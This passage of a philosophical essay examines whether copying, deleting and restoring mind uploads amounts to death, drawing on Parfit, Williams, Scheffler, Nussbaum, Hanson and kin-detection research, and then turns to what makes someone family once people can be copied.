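Parfit thinks the least bad description is that he is neither of the two resulting men. But each man has everything that would have made a single transplant as good as survival, and the other man's existence doesn't change that. So Parfit's relation to each of them contains what matters in survival, even though it isn't identity. In ordinary life, identity and what matters in survival always occur together, which is why people take identity to be the important thing.

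The same argument applies to Mara, because copying is fission without the surgery. She has no reason to dread becoming two the way she would dread dying. If the operator deletes one of the two a moment later, what matters in Mara's survival continues in the other.

David Lewis tried to preserve the importance of identity. He proposed that there were two people from the start, who shared a single life until the division, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. The deletion would then kill somebody who had been alive since Mara was born. Mark Johnston made a different objection, that a rare and puzzling case shouldn't overturn a concern that makes good sense everywhere else. His objection has some force for people who will never divide, but it is much weaker for uploads, who could easily do so.

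Most people may not share the assumption that rules out surviving as both. Sara Weaver and John Turri reported in 2018 that participants across several studies consistently judged that one person was in two places at once after a duplication. The judgement may still be incoherent, but it suggests that people ordinarily use "the same person" less strictly than philosophers supposed.

Fission also affects whether Mara survived her scan. Chalmers sets out two arguments about a man called Dave that can't both be right. If a scan leaves biological Dave unharmed, his upload seems to be someone else, and it is hard to see how destroying biological Dave would turn the upload into him. But if engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, he seems to survive each step and therefore all of them, and speeding up the process makes no obvious difference. Chalmers thinks an optimist should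 answer the first argument by treating the scan as fission. He thinks a pessimist's best answer to the second is that gradual replacement does something essential that instant replacement leaves out.

### Williams and the fear of pain

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams had already given a powerful reason to distrust arguments of this kind. He tells the same story twice. In the first version, a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Before the exchange, each must say, on purely selfish grounds, which body should later receive $100,000 and which should be tortured. It seems sensible for A to want the money to go to B's body, which will have A's memories. The two people appear to have swapped bodies.

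In the second version, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that he will erase your memories first, which doesn't comfort you. He will then give you invented memories, or memories copied from a real person, and finally he will give that person yours. Williams can't find a step at which it would become reasonable to stop being afraid. But the last step describes the same events as the first version, from A's side, so it seems you should fear what will happen to your body after all, even if it no longer has your memories.

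Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno found in 2010 that most of their participants gave psychological answers when asked in general terms what makes a future person the same person. But when told about a man who would lose all his distinctive memories and traits and then have painful injections, most said that he would feel the pain.

Williams's argument works less well for Mara than for the people he had in mind. In his story, the same body and brain remain throughout, and the fear can be about what happens to them. But an operator could wipe Mara's memories and also move the emptied program to another machine overnight. If that program then suffers, it is hard to say what would make the suffering hers.

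His test still reveals something Parfit leaves out. Suppose the operator announces before copying that one copy will be in pain tomorrow. Mara has reason to be frightened, whichever copy it is. If he announces it an hour after the copying and names the other machine, the Mara on this machine may be horrified for her double but needn't brace herself. Yet in both cases, Mara before the copying has the same psychological ties to each copy. Parfit could reply that fear is a poor guide to what matters, because it evolved in creatures that never divided. He may be right, but Mara wanted to know what her fear was about, and how it varies between the cases is evidence of that.

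### Losing five minutes and losing a year

Parfit distinguishes connectedness, which comes in degrees, from continuity, which is a chain of strong connections. Two stages of a person are strongly connected if they share at least half the direct links, such as memories and intentions, that hold from one day to the next in most people's lives. If Mara loses five minutes in a restoration, she is still almost completely connected to the woman who was running when the machine failed. If this happened every week, she would lose a little over four hours a year.

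How serious the loss is depends on how much Mara had changed since the backup and whether anyone can help her catch up. Length isn't a good measure of this, because her daughter could announce a pregnancy during five lost minutes, while a dull year, though about 105,000 times as long, might contain little besides commuting and television.

*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* concludes from a series of such losses that death would become a matter of degree. Shriya, a conscious AI with humanlike emotions, dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months earlier, and has to retake her knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, a woman of 35 would come back aged 25. If it dated from when Shriya was five, a child would come back who might grow into someone quite different.

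Promises and punishments are harder to divide smoothly. Suppose the old Shriya agreed in July to lecture in China, and the restored one remembers nothing after March and dreads the trip. According to the essay, perhaps she should go, but she might not have to if the gap were five years. It is also unclear whether she should go to prison for a crime the old Shriya committed in July. A commenter argues for punishing her because otherwise anyone who didn't mind losing a few months could commit a crime and then return to an innocent backup.

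A court would have to set a cutoff for how much loss counts as death, just as the law sets a voting age. But Mara can dread a ten-year loss much more than a five-minute one without deciding where that cutoff is.

### A day's work and a forgotten evening

The short-lived copy's day is also missing from Mara's memory, which makes the copy's ending seem similar to amnesia. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on Hanson's book, mentions his piece *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, about someone who goes to a party and keeps no memory of it. Few people would think such a guest dies when she falls asleep. If Mara's copy works from nine to five and then ends, the Mara who carries on has likewise lost only some hours she never remembers.

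Parfit had noticed the same thing about himself. Certain sleeping pills left him awake for an hour but wiped out his memory of the last part of it. If he solved a practical problem during the part he would forget, he had to write himself a letter and leave it where he would find it in the morning, as he would for another person.

But Parfit did wake up in the morning. The man who found the letter had slept in the same bed, had the same headache and might have kept some trace of the evening, since amnesia often spares moods and practised skills. The ended copy has no later self of its own. Mara wakes the next day, but she was already living separately from the copy the day before, having lunch with her daughter while it did the accounts. By Williams's test, a guest told during the party that she will have a toothache tomorrow can expect to feel it, but a copy told at four o'clock that Mara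 will have one cannot.

This is less comfortable if the operator instead pauses Mara at nine, runs the copy until five, ends it and then resumes Mara. Someone worked all day, stopped, and was followed by a woman who remembers nothing after nine. The same thing happens if Mara works all day, her machine fails at five, and the operator restores her from that morning's backup. Shriya makes a similar point in her own defence when she says that restoring her differs from copying her only in the delay before installation.

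So if the copy's ending is a death because nobody carries that day forward, a restoration that loses a day involves a death too. The restored Mara fills a place that would otherwise be empty, which matters a great deal to her daughter but makes no difference to the experience of the woman whose machine failed. The alternative is to say that neither event is a death, and that a conscious being may stop for ever without dying as long as someone similar enough carries on. People easily accept that about the last five minutes before a crash, but they are likely to find it harder to accept about a copy that has run for a month and made friends.

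### What makes death bad

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to fear, because it hasn't come while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. Thomas Nagel answered in *Death* (1970) that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. On this view, the loss is the difference between the life someone had and the life she would have had.

How much a short-lived copy loses when it is ended depends on what would have happened otherwise. If it could have run for another 40 good years, it loses those years. If the operator would never have made it without a plan to end it at five o'clock that day, it has gained a day. An employer will naturally prefer the second comparison, but once the copy exists and can go on, it has a future to lose. Similarly, a couple who had a child only because they planned to kill it at 20 couldn't excuse the killing by saying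 that the child would otherwise never have lived.

Jeff McMahan adds that a lost future matters less to someone who is only weakly connected to it, which is one reason he thinks death is worse for a young adult than for a newborn. That doesn't help the employer either, because the copy has all of Mara's memories and plans and so is as strongly connected to its next 40 years as she is to hers.

On another account, death is bad because it thwarts desires, especially those that give people a reason to go on living. A second Mara makes a large difference here. If the deleted copy wanted the girl to finish school with someone to help her, the other Mara will see to it. But nobody else can satisfy the deleted copy's desire to attend the ceremony, because "I" in its thoughts referred to that copy.

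Mara's daughter might lose nothing or a good deal, depending on which copy of her mother is deleted. If she never met the copy that did the accounts, deleting it doesn't change her life. But suppose she spent a month's holiday with one copy while the other worked, and the operator deletes the one who was on holiday. The remaining copy still loves her as a mother but doesn't remember the trip.

The purest case of a redundant copy is one that never diverges. Two machines run Mara in step, with identical inputs, and an operator switches one off. Here the accounts give these answers:

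| What makes death bad | Is switching off a redundant copy bad? |
|---|---|
| The loss of future goods | Yes, if each machine has experiences of its own |
| Thwarted desires | Only desires about oneself, if there were two selves |
| The end of a character and its projects | No, because both continue |
| The loss to other people | No, because nobody can tell |

The first two answers depend on how many streams of experience there were. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in exactly the same state have twice as much experience as one. If he is wrong and there was only one stream, the operator removed a spare machine and harmed nobody.

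### Hanson, Karnofsky and their critics

Hanson expects uploads to see such a copy's ending as "a part of them they choose not to remember". In his scenario, many of these copies exist for about an hour of their own time. *Book Review* compares the ending to going to sleep and handing the work back to another version of oneself. The essay also describes a scheme in which thousands of copies pool their retirement savings, and when they stop work, one chosen at random continues and the rest disappear.

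Hanson's phrase fits Mara's perspective at nine o'clock, because she makes the choice and will be the one who doesn't remember. By five the copy has had its own day, and it may wish that someone would remember it. Hanson's other views make that wish likely. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by the science writer John Horgan, Hanson says that uploads would keep mostly the same desires as humans "even when those desires are no longer functional", and wanting not to end is surely one of them.

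*Book Review* argues that it hardly matters whether the relaxed attitude is correct, because at least some uploads will have it, and they will be the ones who volunteer. This is a prediction about which minds will become common, so Mara can accept it and still refuse. Volunteers also needn't believe that they will survive, just as a soldier may knowingly and willingly go to his death for people he loves.

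Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks that a person stops existing at every moment and that a new one with her memories takes her place. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality and will continue his projects and relationships. If someone vaporised him and built a copy elsewhere, he would regard it as teleporting. He thinks his death would be bad mainly because those relationships and projects would stop. So he needn't see the end of one copy among several as a disaster, though the erasure of every copy would be one.

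The view is simple and handles all five cases without asking who is identical to whom. But it seems to base self-concern on the wrong thing. Mara at 80 may have less in common with Mara now than a like-minded colleague does, yet Mara still has a special reason to save for her own old age. Chalmers's example of a perfect twin raises the same doubt. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but from a selfish point of view that outcome would seem much worse than surviving himself.

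Karnofsky suggests that anyone horrified by the idea of being constantly replaced should try believing it for a week, and he expects the terror to fade. He says he probably doesn't fear death the way most people do. He also cites Parfit's claim that the Buddha held a similar view. In a 2018 study, Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues compared Hindus, Westerners and several groups of Buddhists. Tibetan monks denied most strongly that the self continues over time, and the researchers expected them to fear death least, but they feared it more than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a little of their own lives to extend someone else's. The study can't show that the belief caused the fear, but it gives reason not to assume that a new theory of the self will remove the fear of death.

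Some advocates of uploading treat the fear as a plain mistake. *Killed by bad philosophy* imagines grandchildren who can't understand why people refused to preserve and upload their brains when science had located memory, skill and personality in the wiring. Science may well show that memories depend on the wiring, but it doesn't follow that whoever has the wiring is the person who died. Hanson observes that the upload remembers being the human a moment before the scan, and that someone would have to convince it that it isn't. Its confidence is little evidence that Mara survived, because it would have the same memories if she hadn't.

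Some people lose their fear of death after meditation, drugs or philosophical argument changes how they think of themselves. *My attitude towards death* asks whether this is more like learning a fact or more like coming to value something else. What counts as death for someone who can be copied depends largely on the answer. The author doubts that there is any fact about which of two duplicates is "really me", and can easily imagine a future in which people's wish to survive has been replaced by a wish for a copy to survive. The author would still strongly prefer a scan that left the original alive.

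If Mara feared death because she believed the scan would destroy her soul, and there are no souls, then losing the fear would correct a mistake. If she just didn't want her experience to stop, Parfit and Karnofsky have given her a new description of what happens when it stops, and she can accept that description and still not want it to stop. Asking Mara at nine which it was would be easier, but the copy is the one about to stop, so an employer who wanted to know could ask the copy at five o'clock, when the accounts are finished, and offer to keep it running.

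## Do values shaped by mortality and scarcity outlast them?

Suppose the employer makes the offer and the copy accepts. It may have more time ahead of it than any of Mara's ancestors had, but it still admires courage, keeps its promises and hates to waste an afternoon. Mara learned these values among people who expected to live about 80 years and were usually short of time or money. Some philosophers think the values would lose their point without those limits.

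### Scheffler on limited time

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that an endless life would hardly be a life at all, because people learned to value things while their time was running out. Oskam and Buben (2026), in *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality*, divide his argument into three parts:

- Stages: people decide what to do partly by where they are in life. An immortal could never be middle-aged, because her life would have no middle.
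- Risk: ideas such as danger, harm and safety developed among creatures that could die. Someone who couldn't die would have little at stake in firefighting or skydiving.
- Urgency: people with limited time have to decide what is worth doing and what to leave out.

Scheffler thinks people wouldn't have formed their present values without knowing that they would die, and he doubts that those values would last if death disappeared. He doesn't claim that death by itself makes things valuable.

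Oskam and Buben reply that someone who can't die can still lose everything else, and would have to live with the loss for ever. They also point out that many opportunities have their own deadlines. Nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once the contests have stopped, and Mara's daughter was six for only one year, however long Mara lasts. Scheffler concedes in a footnote that immortals would still be short of time in some ways, though he thinks the limit set by death matters most. That seems doubtful for a parent. Mara hurried home on weekdays because her daughter was growing up, and hardly ever because she herself would die.

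Their answer about stages is less convincing. They follow Henri Bergson, who held that people experience time as a continuous flow, and conclude that life stages are abstractions. They also borrow Chappell's comparison of a life to a rope, with projects as its overlapping strands. Death then interrupts several projects without completing anything. But people still plan by stages. Mara spent her twenties training because she expected to work for 40 years afterwards, and an upload aged 200 has no such expectation to plan by.

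Scheffler's argument about leaving something behind is stronger, and it concerns other people's survival. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. Many projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem much less worth doing. He concludes that much of what people care about matters to them only because they expect others to live on after them. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence* he adds that people's confidence in their values depends far more on this expectation than on their own survival.

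So a longer life wouldn't by itself give Mara a reason to plant an orchard, but having others to enjoy it would. If she is still there in 100 years, she can prune the trees herself, and her wish to leave something behind becomes a wish to look after it. She would no longer need to hand things over, just as a surgeon who never retires doesn't have to train a successor. But the surgeon's juniors may never get her job.

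### Williams on boredom

Bernard Williams made the best-known case against endless life in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at age 42 for 300 years. She has lost interest in everything, refuses another dose and dies.

Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Mara wants her toothache to stop if she is going to be alive next week, but that desire gives her no reason to stay alive. Her desire to see her daughter grow up does, and Williams calls desires like it categorical. He then says that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it is still Mara and the life suits the aims for which she now wants to go on living. She will eventually be bored if her character stays the same, because she will have done everything that such a character can care about. But if her character changes enough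 to give her new interests, the future life will no longer serve the aims for which she wanted it.

John Martin Fischer replies that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures. Someone who climbs a mountain just to prove she can has no reason to climb it again, but she can enjoy good food and music all her life. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) notes that Fischer's reply requires people to space such pleasures out. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) also distinguish several kinds of boredom and immortality, and argue against the claim that immortality must lead to boredom.

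Fischer makes permanent boredom look much less certain. But wanting many repeatable pleasures is more like wanting a toothache to end than wanting to see a daughter grow up. If Mara is going to be alive, she would rather have a good dinner than a bad one. It is less clear that another 10,000 good dinners would give her a reason to stay alive. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes replies to this problem. Some categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, may be inexhaustible, such as a scientist's desire to understand the universe. People might also recover a desire by forgetting that they had satisfied it.

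An upload could deliberately forget experiences to escape boredom. If engineers learned to remove single memories, Mara could hear her favourite opera for the first time every evening. Forgetting an opera seems harmless. But to want to bring up a first child again, she might have to forget the one she had, and so give up what she most wanted to live for.

Gorman thinks the best version of Williams's argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a strong argument against a life nobody can leave. But Elina could refuse the elixir, and Hanson expects uploads usually to have a right to suicide. Mara could therefore decide a century at a time whether to go on living. Hauskeller's *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) defends Williams's view that a radically extended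 life would end in indifference to the world and oneself. Such indifference is harder to guard against, because an indifferent person may no longer care enough to leave.

Hanson predicts that minds grow inflexible after a few centuries of subjective experience. If so, uploads would face the problem of a fixed character. His figure is surprisingly close to Elina's 300 years, but neither is evidence, since hers comes from a play and his from an analogy with other complex systems. Linssen and Lemmens add that a human brain's memories might interfere with one another over thousands of years. If either prediction is right, an upload would be more likely to get stuck than to change beyond recognition.

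### Nussbaum on virtue

Martha Nussbaum argued in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that many virtues also depend on mortality. Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, sets out her reasons. Courage is a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation restrains appetites that could make people ill and eventually kill them. Justice and generosity deal with things like food, which people need to stay alive. Nussbaum thought that if children didn't need parents to survive, human relationships would become "optional, playful", like those of Homer's gods.

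Fischer answers that people can be brave about pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love. Children who couldn't die would still suffer without care, and whether people lived decently would still depend on how fairly resources were distributed. A failed marriage might even matter more if the unhappiness could last indefinitely. He also imagines an immortal philosopher who is proud of publishing one paper in a leading journal, and whose colleagues ask why she has published only one in all that time.

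Nussbaum's earlier work allowed for this reply. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes the view that courage requires a risk of death "or of serious damage", and many things besides death cause serious damage. In a 2013 essay, Nussbaum largely accepted Fischer's criticism and came to regard her earlier argument as a false consolation.

Part of her argument still holds. A virtue needs something at stake, and uploading changes what that is. Mara isn't being brave if she runs into a burning virtual house with a backup five minutes old and her pain switched off. But it would be brave of her to publicly accuse the company that owns her hardware of mistreating its uploads, because the company could harm her without killing her, by slowing her down, editing her or cutting her off from her daughter.

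### Do people value things because they will die?

Terror management theory makes a psychological claim similar to Scheffler's. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed it in the 1980s from Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death*. They proposed that people know they will die, and would be terrified by this if their culture didn't let them feel part of something lasting. The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will defend their culture's values more strongly.

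In an early test, published in 1989, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 American judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Half had first written about what would happen to them when they died and how the thought made them feel. Those judges set an average bail of $455, while the others averaged $50. In a more typical experiment, students write about either their own death or an unrelated subject, such as dental pain or watching television. After a short distraction, they read one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it, then rate the writers. The theory predicts that students who wrote about death will favour the patriotic writer more than the other students do.

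In 2010 Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 such experiments from 164 articles and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder of death and the response. That is a fairly large effect for social psychology, though it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in participants' responses. Combining published experiments also overstates an effect if researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect.

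Many Labs 4, led by Richard Klein, repeated one of the essay experiments, published by Greenberg and colleagues in 1994. The published analysis covered 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Supporters of the theory objected that an early version of the analysis had broken the project's own rules by including laboratories with too few participants. Klein's team acknowledged that the original result might have depended on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist. Failing to replicate one experiment doesn't refute the whole theory, but it is a good reason to put less trust in the average from 2010.

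Linssen and Lemmens wrote before this replication and relied on the theory. They infer that uploading could reduce the chance of death but not abolish the fear of it. Uploads would have fewer reminders of death, such as illness and funerals, but a computer virus or a rumour of war could bring the fear back, much as terrorism frightens people it is very unlikely to kill. They worry that a guaranteed existence could make people passive and uninterested in leaving a legacy, but they think no upload would have such a guarantee.

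They also describe a study in which researchers told participants that a university would store lifelike avatars of them for future generations. When participants learned that nobody would keep the avatars, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. Their anger suggests that people like the idea of being preserved, though the participants may also have resented being deceived.

The evidence supports only part of this inference. Uploads who know they can be destroyed would probably still fear destruction, because an emulation would copy the capacity for fear. Whether this fear drives people to build things that will outlast them is much less certain. Everyone in the experiments expected to die, including the control group, who wrote about television, so the results don't show how people would behave if they didn't expect to die. The experiments also measured changes in bail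 and essay ratings, which are weak evidence about why someone loves a daughter or plants an orchard.

### Why an upload would still run short

Scheffler assumes that a person either dies or is never at any risk of death. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, makes a related distinction between an endless life and one that lasts a million years. Mara's upload has no fixed lifespan, but something could destroy it at any time. Linssen and Lemmens quote Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or alter an emulation. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that war, bankruptcy or sabotage would destroy Mara and all her backups, she would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

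Mara would also have to pay for her hardware. In Hanson's scenario, almost all wages are within about four times the cost of running an upload, and many uploads work 12 hours a day. They don't go hungry, and those running at ordinary speeds can cross a city instantly by appearing in a virtual room. Mara wouldn't have to live on these wages if she owned enough property or a government supported her, but someone would still have to provide the computers.

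Hanson thinks the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed. *Book Review* uses an illustrative rent of $100 for a year at human speed. With that figure and the same 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, speed makes these differences:

| Speed | Rent per calendar year | Experience per calendar year | Chance of lasting one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human | $100,000 | 1,000 years | Over 99.99% |
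| Human | $100 | 1 year | 99.9% |
| One-thousandth of human | $0.10 | 8.8 hours | 37% |

A year of experience costs $100 at any speed. A fast upload finishes that year before much can go wrong in the outside world, while a slow one needs the world to stay peaceful for 1,000 years.

Distance becomes a problem again when uploads run fast. Hanson calculates that uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk naturally in virtual reality. At 1,500 kilometres, even a light-speed signal would take 10 subjective seconds to make the round trip. Storage is also limited, and a backup every five minutes adds up to more than 10 million in a century. Unless engineers found a way to store only the changes, Mara would have to choose which past selves to keep.

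Life stages would also return. Hanson expects most uploads to be near their most productive age, often a subjective 50 or more, with retirement still ahead. At 1,000 times human speed, Mara would live through 300 years in less than four months. She could learn what to expect by watching older copies of herself in the same job. Scheffler's worry about shapeless lives therefore applies poorly to these uploads, because they would have careers and old age, though not necessarily death.

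### Thrift

Mara's grandmother taught her never to throw bread away. In a virtual kitchen, bread takes almost no resources to make, and eating the stale end of a loaf saves nothing for anyone else. If Mara valued thrift because waste uses up what someone may need later, she should now be careful with computing resources. She would run no faster than a task required and delete backups she was never going to use. She might still finish the bread in memory of her grandmother, but she would be doing it out of loyalty rather than thrift.

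Thrift also includes saving for old age, and uploads, unlike humans, can stretch their savings by running more slowly. *Book Review* describes an upload with $10 in savings, enough for about five weeks at human speed. If she invests it at 1% instead, she earns 10 cents a year, which pays for running at one-thousandth of human speed for as long as the bond and the computers last. She would take 100 years to experience the same five weeks, but could continue beyond that.

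Whether this is prudent depends on the yearly interest rate, r, and the yearly chance of losing everything, h. If neither changes, by waiting she can expect about r/h times as much experience as her savings would buy at once. With interest at 1% and a risk of 0.1%, she can expect 10 times as much, or about a year. If the risk is 2%, she can expect only half as much, and it would be wiser to spend the money now. A thrifty upload would therefore have to pay close attention to political stability. Hanson thinks instability would limit how long slow retirees last, and *Book Review* jokes that one might get only a couple of subjective minutes before a war destroyed the data centre.

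### Generosity

Nussbaum connected generosity with things that people need to live. Uploads don't need food. If Mara sends another upload a virtual feast that anyone can copy freely, she may be showing good taste or affection, but she gives up very little.

If the uploaded Mara pays $10 of a friend's rent for running time and can't earn it back, she gives up five weeks of her own experience at human speed. This is more like sharing food in a famine than giving an ordinary present. A poor upload could therefore have to sacrifice more to be generous than the biological Mara did, since she could give away $10 without shortening her life.

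Mara's speed gives her another way to be generous. Suppose she works at 1,000 times human speed and slows down to talk to her biological daughter for an hour. The rent for that hour is tiny, but her colleagues live through almost six weeks. They may finish the project without her, and her friends may move on. Her daughter gets an hour of her attention, as before, and might never realise how much more Mara gave up for it.

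### A promise for life

Mara and her husband Daniel promised at 30 to stay together for life, and both are now uploads. When they made the promise, they expected to live about 50 more years. They didn't specify how long it would last because they didn't need to, and they assumed that the years would pass at the same rate for both.

Hanson suggests that some uploaded couples might run at different speeds. If Daniel took a job at 1,000 times human speed while Mara stayed at 1, he would live through 50 years in about 18 of her days. He could be faithful to her for all 50 years and spend almost none of that time with her. To keep a promise to share their lives, they would have to agree on a speed, or at least on how much time to spend at the same one. They would also have to decide whether "until death" covers a deletion that leaves a backup.

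It is harder to say how long the couple's marriage promise lasts. They could treat it as covering 50 years, since each had roughly that in mind. Or they could take it literally and stay together as long as both exist, though after 300 years neither might have much in common with the person who promised. Fifty years is closer to the burden they knowingly accepted, but they also gave each other the security of not having to wonder each decade whether the other would renew. Either can release the other, and after three centuries that may be the kind thing to do. But neither should assume that the promise expired on their fiftieth anniversary, because at 30 neither would have agreed to a marriage with an end date.

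## Who is family once people can be copied?

When Mara and Daniel married, there was only one of each, and their daughter was born with one mother. An operator can change that overnight by copying any of the three. Every copy of Mara would remember the birth and expect to put the girl to bed that evening. In most families, people's feelings make it obvious who belongs to whom, but those feelings depend on cues that were reliable only while people couldn't be copied.

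### How people recognise relatives

People can't see each other's genes, so they have to recognize relatives by other signs. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults, whether or not they are related. This lack of attraction would be useful because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two defective copies of the same gene (Bressan and Kramer, 2015, *Human Kin Detection*).

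The best-known evidence comes from the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel where children used to live in a children's house with others their age. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up this way. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had spent their first six years together without a break. Nobody had forbidden such marriages. But marriage records are an indirect measure of attraction, since young people also left for military service and met others there. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people from kibbutzim for a study published in 2009. Few described any aversion to their peers, and many remembered finding them attractive.

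Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, studied actual siblings. They proposed that the brain keeps an estimate, called a kinship index, of how closely related each familiar person is, and that the same estimate influences both generosity and sexual aversion. Older children have a very good cue because they see their mother caring for the new baby. Younger children weren't alive when their older siblings were babies, so they would have to rely on how long the two have lived together.

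Over 600 people, mostly in their late teens or early twenties, answered the researchers' questionnaires. To measure generosity, the researchers asked 154 of them how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. This produced scores for 287 pairs. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 wrongs, including incest between strangers. These are the correlations between each response and the years that the participant had lived with the sibling:

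| Response | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust (rating, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People without the newborn cue were more generous the longer they had lived with their sibling, and about 14 to 18 years of living together had the same effect as the cue. People with the cue were generous however long they had lived together. Time together also predicted most responses better than people's beliefs about whether they were related, and it still mattered when they knew that the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling.

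A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in generosity. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants had seen their mother with the baby, but assumed they had if they had lived with the younger child from birth and were certain they shared a mother. Later studies disagree about details. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found support for a sensitive period in early childhood, which Lieberman and colleagues had doubted. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study, living with a sibling of the other sex didn't have the expected effect. But *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* supports the broader claim, since it found that living together influenced siblings' relationships more than genetic relatedness did.

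Mara probably loves her daughter because of what they went through together, since her brain has no direct access to the girl's genes. An emulation of Mara would preserve the effects of that experience, so every copy would love the girl. If an operator copied the girl, both girls would match everything Mara's brain had learned about her. Mara would have much less reason to feel that a copy of herself was family. She didn't grow up with the copy or see her mother hold it as a baby. Its face might help a little, since people tend to trust faces that resemble their own, but the copy would otherwise feel like a stranger to her, even though it had her memories.

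### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why animals help their relatives at all. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread if

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help. The relatedness between the two, r, is roughly the probability that the relative inherited the same gene as the helper from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for identical twins.

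Suppose an animal that helps a relative has two fewer offspring, and the relative raises three more. If the relative is a sibling, relatedness times benefit (rB) is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. That is less than 2, so the gene for helping becomes rarer. If the relative is an identical twin, rB is 1 × 3, or 3, and the gene spreads. The gene would also spread if the help let a sibling raise five more offspring, because 0.5 × 5 is 2.5.

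Neither Mara's upload nor its copy has any working genes, so coming from the same woman doesn't establish that r = 1. Genes helped build the brain that the emulation reproduces, but an operator can copy the emulation without copying any genes. Uploads also can't have regular children, as Oesterheld notes, so B and C are both zero whatever Mara does for her copy.

Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, and he never meant it as advice. Counting years of running time instead of offspring doesn't turn it into a good account of a mother's values. Suppose an operator offers Mara a choice between five extra years for her copy and eight for her daughter. Weighted by relatedness, the copy's years count as 1 × 5, or 5, and the daughter's as 0.5 × 8, or 4, so by the rule Mara should choose the copy. But Mara has always put her daughter first. Many biological mothers would give up five years of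 their own lives to give a child eight, and learning the rule wouldn't change their minds.

Identical twins already show how far Hamilton's rule is from the way people think about their families. If Mara had an identical twin, she would be as closely related to her twin's daughter as to her own. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* cites a study in which adults in general said they would be more willing to go to jail or donate a kidney for their own child than for a niece or nephew. A commenter in the online discussion *How identical twin sisters feel about nieces vs their own daughters* thinks such closeness comes from simple mechanisms, such as giving birth to a child or spending a lot of time with someone. Nancy Segal and colleagues reported in 2007, however, that identical twins felt closer to their twins' children than fraternal twins did. That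 fits Hamilton's rule, but identical twins may also see more of each other and therefore of each other's children.

### What makes someone a mother

Mara has several different ties to her daughter, and she has never had to say which of them makes her the girl's mother:

- Descent: the girl grew from her egg and in her body.
- Shared history: they remember the same holidays and quarrels.
- Care given: Mara fed her, taught her to read and sat up with her when she was ill.
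- Promises: she told the girl that she would always look after her.
- Legal role: she can sign school forms and consent to an operation.

Adoption has always separated descent from the other parts of parenthood. Reproductive medicine divided descent itself, because one woman can now supply the egg (the genetic mother), another can carry the pregnancy (the gestational mother) and a third can raise the child (the social mother).

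In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the California Supreme Court had to choose between a child's birth mother and genetic mother. Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. Anna Johnson agreed, for $10,000, to carry an embryo made from Calvert's egg and her husband Mark's sperm. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and each went to court to claim the child. State law treated both giving birth and a genetic tie as evidence of motherhood, but the court declined to recognise two mothers. It ruled that when the two ties belong to different women, the mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child she would raise as her own, and so it recognised Calvert. Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, arguing that the court should have asked what was best for the child.

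Intention broke the tie because only one of the women had planned to raise the baby. It wouldn't help a judge choose between copies of Mara, since they would all remember planning to have her daughter. Copying leaves most of the other ties equal too, at least for a while:

| | Six Maras, one daughter | One Mara, two daughters | Two Daniels, one Mara | Upload and biological Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
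| Descent | Equal | Equal | Doesn't apply | Only one body gave birth |
| Shared history | Equal until the copying | Equal until the copying | Equal until the copying | Equal until the scan |
| Care given | Soon differs | Soon differs | Soon differs | Soon differs |
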